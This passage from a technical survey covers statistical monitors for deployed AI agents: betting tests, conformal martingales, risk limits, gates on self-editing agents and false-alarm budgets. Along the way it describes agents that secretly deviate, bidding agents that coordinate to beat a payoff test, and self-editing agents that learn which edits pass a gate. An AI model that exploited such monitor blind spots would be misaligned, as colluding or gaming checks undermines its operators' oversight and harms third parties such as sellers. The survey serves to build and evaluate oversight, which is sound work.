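The experiment used 150 trials for each of several values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.5, with a threshold of 20. The average delay grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the rate that theory predicts for small deviations. In states with a clear path, the equilibrium attacker moves towards the goal 96% of the time. If all states were like this, detection would take about 32 moves at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 99 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Halving $\varepsilon$ would thus roughly triple the delay rather than quadruple it, because these deviations are still too large for the $1/\varepsilon^2$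 rule to be exact.

The other game was a chase on a 10-by-10 grid with three predators and one prey. The prescribed policy was a random walk, which is not an equilibrium for a predator trying to catch the prey. One predator secretly mixed in moves towards the prey. The share of these moves was unknown, so the monitor averaged over five possible values from 10% to 90%. The detection delay again grew roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In one run with a true share of 60%, the wealth passed 20 after eight moves, seven of them towards the prey.

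### What the tests would need from real agents

These games have known rules and a handful of actions, and none of the players was a language model. To use the payoff test on real agents, the operator must be able to calculate what other actions would have earned. This is easy with a table of payoffs but much harder when an agent negotiates with a supplier, who would have answered a different offer differently. The threshold also depends on the number of possible actions, and a language model can write an unlimited number of messages. The operator would have to group them into a few types, such as accepting, refusing or making a new offer.

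The proof for the payoff test also assumes that rounds are independent, which agents with memories will often violate. Suppose the first agent mixes as before, and the second uses format A in 5/11 of all rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium, but alternates between long stretches of A and of B. Averaged over all rounds, neither agent can gain by always choosing the same format. During a stretch of A, however, the bettor from the example with $\lambda = 0.5$ profits whenever the first agent chooses B, and one unit typically grows to 80 within about 60 rounds. This is no longer a false alarm if the operator uses a stricter null hypothesis, that no agent can gain by switching in any round, given everything that has happened so far, because the first agent could have noticed the pattern and used it.

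The policy test allows such dependence but requires the probability of every action in every state. A language-model agent's state includes the whole conversation, so the same state rarely occurs twice. An operator might estimate the probabilities by running the approved version many times on the same conversation. Errors in these estimates can cause false alarms, just as an error in an estimated breach rate can.

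Both tests also start with one unit and check for a deviation present from the first round. To detect agents that change after months of normal play, the operator would have to add the restarts described for late changes.

### Equilibrium and harm

Players can all earn more by leaving an equilibrium. In the main experiment, both deviating players earned more than in the mixed equilibrium, 0.62 instead of 0.52 for the first and 0.42 instead of 0.41 for the second. The payoff test rejects because each could have earned still more.

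In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two agents earn 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both agents cooperate in every round, the bettor who bets that one of them would earn more by defecting gains 20% per round with $\lambda = 0.5$, and the alarm comes after 25 rounds.

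Such cooperation can be rational when the game continues, because an agent that defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Capitaine and colleagues build on this by having players agree on a strategy that gives each of them at least the payoff of a one-round equilibrium, test each other for compliance, and switch permanently to that equilibrium after an alarm. The threat of switching works only if players care enough about later rounds, and they must care more if detection is slower. A false alarm ends the cooperation for good, so Capitaine and colleagues limit the probability of ever raising one. An operator who wants agents to cooperate should likewise test whether they follow the agreed strategy, because the payoff test would flag cooperation as a fault.

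Agents in equilibrium can also do harm. Two agents that both skip a security check may be in equilibrium if neither would gain by checking alone. The payoff test can also miss secret coordination. It does not test whether agents choose independently, so agents that coordinate pass as long as none of them would gain by always choosing one action. The agents with the shared schedule, for example, earn 0.8 and 0.6 on average, and either would lose by settling on one format. This is harmless for file formats, but two bidding agents could take turns winning auctions in the same way. The test would not detect the seller's loss, because it uses only the agents' own payoffs.

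## Agents whose normal behaviour changes

Many agents are meant to change. They store what they learn from users and from each other, and their operators replace models, connect new tools and edit prompts. A test of whether behaviour has stayed the same will correctly raise an alarm after such a change, even a harmless one.

Suppose an update makes an agent look up orders in a new database in 90% of its actions instead of 10%, but the agent still breaks the rule in 2% of its actions. A betting test designed to detect this change in database use reaches a wealth of 1,000 after about five actions, while a test that bets on breaches gains nothing from the update.

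### Testing for harm instead of change

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas separate benign from harmful shifts by their effect on risk, which is the expected value of a loss such as an error or a breach. If $R_0$ is the risk under normal conditions, $R_i$ the risk at observation $i$ and $\epsilon$ a tolerance, their null hypothesis is

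$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t R_i \le R_0 + \epsilon \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The monitor allows any change in the data that keeps the average risk within a limit. It raises an alarm when its confidence bounds show that the average has passed this limit.

It is hard to judge how harmful a shift is from how serious it looks to a person. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it altered ones and tested for a 10% rise in errors. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people would probably find that milder than blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them, which were not consistently harmful.

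Dubey and Huo simulated changes in a question-answering system's scores that left its mistakes unchanged. A conformal test martingale, which tests whether the order of observations matters, raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs for three such changes. A betting test of the error rate raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs for each change.

An operator can also set an absolute limit on risk, such as a breach rate of 2%. This limit does not depend on a reference sample and stays the same when the agent learns. However, the test cannot detect changes that the chosen loss does not measure.

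An average of the risk since the start is slow to reveal a recent increase. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests whether the risk at each step, given everything before it, stays within the limit. This is the same condition as the null hypothesis in the first section, so even a brief rise above the limit counts as a violation.

### Detecting harm without labels

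Measuring risk usually requires labels, which may arrive late or never. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. The second model's predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag observations that probably have large errors. It sets the cut-offs on labelled calibration data to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below a maximum, such as 20%.

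For example, suppose 20% of an agent's runs contain a large error. The second model flags 12% of all runs, 10% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 25% of runs and the wrong flags still make up at most 2%, then at least 23% of runs contain a large error, so the risk has risen above the original 20%. A more sensitive version compares the 23% with the 10% that the model flagged correctly before, but it can also raise an alarm when the second model detects a larger share of the errors and the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

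The false-alarm limit depends on the assumption that wrong flags do not become more common on average. An update that makes the agent's answers longer could violate this assumption if the second model is more likely to flag long answers as errors.

In tests with artificial shifts on four datasets, the second model explained only 10–26% of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false, although the two tests define harm differently. On US census data, where models trained on one state in 2014 predicted incomes in other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the direct approach detected 1%.

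*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops similar alarms for models that keep adapting after deployment. Zhang and colleagues tested a label-free alarm of this kind on images with increasing noise. The risk passed the limit at step 600, but the alarm did not go off during the test. Their own monitor, which combines a few true labels with a model's predictions, raised an alarm at about step 760 when given one true label per step.

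### Fixed and moving baselines

When agents learn from each other, the operator may have no single loss to measure and may want to know whether the group as a whole behaves unusually. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reduces the group's behaviour to one number per time step.

At each step, the researchers ask every agent the same questions and use an embedding model to convert the answers into vectors. They calculate the distance between any two agents' answers, including answers from different times, and place each agent at each time on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible. From this map they make a second one with one point per time step, where two points are close together if the whole group answered similarly at those times. Both maps are one-dimensional in the experiments, so the number they monitor is a point's position.

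The main simulation had five agents and 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed, while each of the other ten answers had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with the answers to a different subset of the questions and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. Agents that replaced old answers with recent ones did much better, but their behaviour never settled.

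A control chart with limits based on steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms about these learning agents because the group drifted away from its earlier average. When the chart recalculated its limits from the previous 200 steps, the group mostly stayed within them. But a chart that keeps updating its limits this way can miss a change that happens slowly enough.

Like Shewhart's original three-sigma chart, neither version limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Helm and colleagues' theory also assumes that normal values are independent and identically distributed, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. They built the maps from all time steps together, so each position depended partly on later data. A live monitor would have to fix the map in advance.

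### Allowing for an expected shift in requests

An operator can keep a false-alarm guarantee by specifying which changes are acceptable. *WATCH* does this for changes in the mix of inputs. A conformal test martingale normally gives all observations equal weight when it ranks the newest one. With weights $w_i$ that add up to one, the p-value becomes

$$p_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_n\}\right),$$

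where the scores $s_i$ and the random tie-breaker $\theta_n$ work as before. Inputs that have become more common get more weight.

Suppose half of the requests in the calibration set were hard, but 80% are hard after new users arrive. Each hard calibration request then gets 1.6 times its usual weight, and each easy one gets 0.4 times. If 10% of the hard calibration requests and 2% of the easy ones had a higher error score than the newest request, the unweighted p-value is about 6% and the weighted p-value is 8.4%. The weighted p-value is correct for the new mix, provided the agent handles each kind of request as before.

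The null hypothesis is that the agent's responses to each kind of input have not changed and that the weights describe the new mix correctly. If it holds, a test that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$. The general theory also requires that a new observation does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. An agent whose next action depends on its latest conversation can violate this condition. The first four versions of the paper omitted the condition, and the fifth gives a counterexample with three observations.

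In practice, a classifier estimates the weights by learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones. A separate martingale monitors the inputs alone and starts the weighting when they appear to have changed. From then on, the program ranks each new observation only against the earlier sample, to save computation. The p-values are no longer independent because they all depend on that same sample, so the exact guarantee does not cover this version.

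Comparing the two martingales also helps to identify the cause of an alarm. If only the weighted one raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs may have changed too much for the weights to correct.

On medical spending data with a harmless change in patients, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. With a 1% false-alarm limit for both methods, the weighted martingale detected harmful changes on three datasets after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a risk test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The risk test is slower partly because it requires evidence that the system makes more mistakes, while the martingale can respond to any change in the scores.

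An expected shift can still be harmful. In the example above, the share of high error scores rises from 6% to 8.4%, but this rise is not grounds for an alarm under the weighted test. An operator who cares about that rise needs a separate limit on risk.

### Gates for agents that edit themselves

Some agents rewrite their own prompts and tools. The operator can test each edit before it takes effect, but an agent that proposes enough edits will eventually get a harmful one past an ordinary test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes SEA, a system that divides one error budget among all the tests.

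SEA leaves the underlying language model unchanged. A gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and admits an edit if

$$L_k - \varepsilon W_k \ge -\epsilon,$$

where $L_k$ is a time-uniform lower bound on the average gain in reward and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss. The penalty $\varepsilon W_k$ allows for the possibility that the edit changes the agent's future tasks. $W_k$ is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, and $\varepsilon$ estimates how strongly the agent's behaviour affects its data. With $L_k = -0.5$ points, $W_k = 4$ points and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the left side is $-1.5$ points, so a tolerance of two points admits the edit. Improvements also increase the penalty, because they too change the distribution of rewards.

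For a total error budget $\delta_0$, the test of edit $k$ uses

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{3.39\, k \log^2(k+1)}.$$

These shares add up to no more than $\delta_0$, however many edits the agent proposes. The first test gets about 61% of $\delta_0$, the second 12% and the tenth 0.5%. If every test is valid, the probability of ever admitting an edit that loses more than the tolerance is at most $\delta_0$. Sengupta leaves open whether this holds for a self-editing agent, which may learn from earlier tests which edits pass the gate and may change the tasks that later tests use. Small permitted losses can also add up over many edits, so a fixed limit on the agent's overall risk is still useful.

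A reduced version of SEA raised the number of software problems solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. Each figure comes from a single run. Sengupta left the gate for edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the gate works.

*PACE* (2026) reports results for a similar gate. When the agent accepted every edit that seemed to raise its score, 33–53% of the accepted edits were not real improvements. A betting test accepted only the one real improvement, at error levels from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 test problems. In another experiment with a small model, the agent without the gate accepted about 15 edits because of chance variation, and its accuracy on new problems fell below its starting level. With the gate, it accepted almost none and kept its original accuracy.

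### One error budget across upgrades

After an agent is upgraded, the monitor must estimate a new limit for normal behaviour, and that estimate may be wrong. If 100 independent estimates each have a 5% chance of error, at least one is almost certainly wrong. Dubey and Huo cap the total chance of error across all the estimates. They also carry a single bettor's wealth, the test's running measure of evidence for a change, across every upgrade.

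They monitor a question-answering service that returns a list of possible answers. A miss, $M_t = 1$, is a list without the correct answer. Their method, Anytime-FC-RAG, has three rules:

- The operator chooses each new version before collecting fresh labelled questions to calibrate it.
- Every calibration uses part of a total budget $\delta_{\text{cal}}$, even if the operator then discards the version.
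- The operator fixes the version, its allowed miss rate $b_t$ and the bet $\lambda_t$ before each question arrives.

The calibration yields an upper bound on the new version's miss rate, and this becomes the allowance $b_t$. For example, with 100 questions, a target of 10% and a 1.25% chance of error, the allowance is 17.5%. After each answer, the monitor updates the wealth by

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(M_t-b_t)\bigr).$$

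With $\lambda_t = 1$, a miss multiplies the betting test's wealth by 1.825 and a correct list multiplies it by 0.825. The monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\delta_e$, where $\delta_e$ is the budget for the betting test. The probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta_e + \delta_{\text{cal}}$ over any number of upgrades.

To prove this, imagine a second bettor who makes the same bets but loses everything as soon as a version with a wrong allowance goes into use. This bettor never has an expected profit, so by Ville's inequality the probability that their wealth ever reaches $1/\delta_e$ is at most $\delta_e$. The real bettor's wealth differs only if some allowance is wrong, which has probability at most $\delta_{\text{cal}}$.

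Dubey and Huo tested the method on stored scores from the model Qwen2.5, with a total budget of 5%. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift. In another test, they replaced the model with a smaller one. The average miss rate stayed at 9.9% with fresh calibration but rose to 16.4% with the old model's calibration.

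Keeping the test's wealth across upgrades matters most when upgrades are frequent. With an upgrade every 100 questions and a miss rate four percentage points above the allowance, the continuous test detected the problem in 99.9% of runs. Two methods that restarted at each upgrade, and validly divided the false-alarm budget among the restarts, detected it in 0.6% and 4.5% of runs. The continuous test can still detect a change quickly after a long normal period if it reserves some of its initial wealth for bets that start later.

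The method needs labels for every new version, and it does not test for every loss of quality. A service that aims to miss 10% of answers and is allowed to miss 17.5% can miss 15% without violating the null hypothesis. A worse model may also return longer lists instead of missing more answers, and the monitor does not test list length.

### What a reset does to the false-alarm probability

Resetting the wealth to one after an alarm can't affect the probability of the first false alarm. For an agent that never changes, the restarted test again has at most a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm, provided its guarantee holds whatever happened before. The probability of two false alarms is therefore at most $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, this is 0.25%, and the expected number of false alarms over unlimited time is at most

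$$0.05 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^3 + \dots \approx 0.053.$$

False alarms become likely when the monitor also restarts for other reasons. If the operator repairs the agent after each real change and starts a new test at 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm over 20 tests can reach $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the operator restarts the test every month, even if there has been no alarm, the probability can reach 46% over a year.

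The operator can limit the total false-alarm probability to 5% by giving test $k$ the level $6\alpha/(\pi^2k^2)$, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The alarm threshold then increases from about 33 for the first test to about 4,700 for the twelfth. For an agent whose breach rate rises from 2% to 6%, the expected detection delay grows from about 131 actions in the first test to 316 in the twelfth.

### A monitor that alarmed on every real stream

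A correct guarantee helps little if the agent's own learning violates the null hypothesis. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied this problem in forecasting systems. A small adapter corrected the forecasts of a fixed model and learned from each new result. A conformal test martingale monitored the adapter's errors, and in the full system each alarm made the adapter learn faster.

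The experiments used five real data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic, with three forecasting models, three versions of the system and three random seeds, making 135 runs. Every run raised alarms at the 5% level, whereas a valid test should do so in at most about seven runs on average. Each run produced between 18 and 1,340 alarms, with a reset after each alarm. For a valid test, the probability of 18 false alarms is at most $0.05^{18}$, or about $4\times10^{-24}$, so chance cannot explain the result.

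To find the cause, Han and Qu gave the same monitor independent random scores, and at most one of 60 runs raised an alarm. When they ran the complete system on artificial data without any drift, all 60 runs did. The system's own operation had therefore made the scores dependent on their order. On the real streams, each forecast covered 96 time steps, so neighbouring scores also shared 95 of their 96 target values. The experiments do not show which part of the system was responsible.

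Switching to Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM detectors, which limit how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever raising one, did not help. Applied to the same p-values, both detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

The automatic response to unnecessary alarms made the forecasts worse. During a difficult period in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the adapter in its fast-learning state. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the forecasts diverged in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this to a part of the response that partially reset the adapter's estimate of its uncertainty. When results arrived 96 steps later, no run diverged, but the final average error was still higher than without the monitor.

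The most useful part of the system limited how much the adapter could learn from a single extreme error, but it had no false-alarm guarantee. On the traffic data, artificial spikes raised the error by 373% without this limit and by 11% with it.

Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor on data that satisfy its assumptions and reporting how often it raises alarms on clean data. For a learning agent, the operator can run the complete system on a fixed set of tasks, with its memory and automatic responses switched on, and count the alarms before letting any alarm change the deployed agent.
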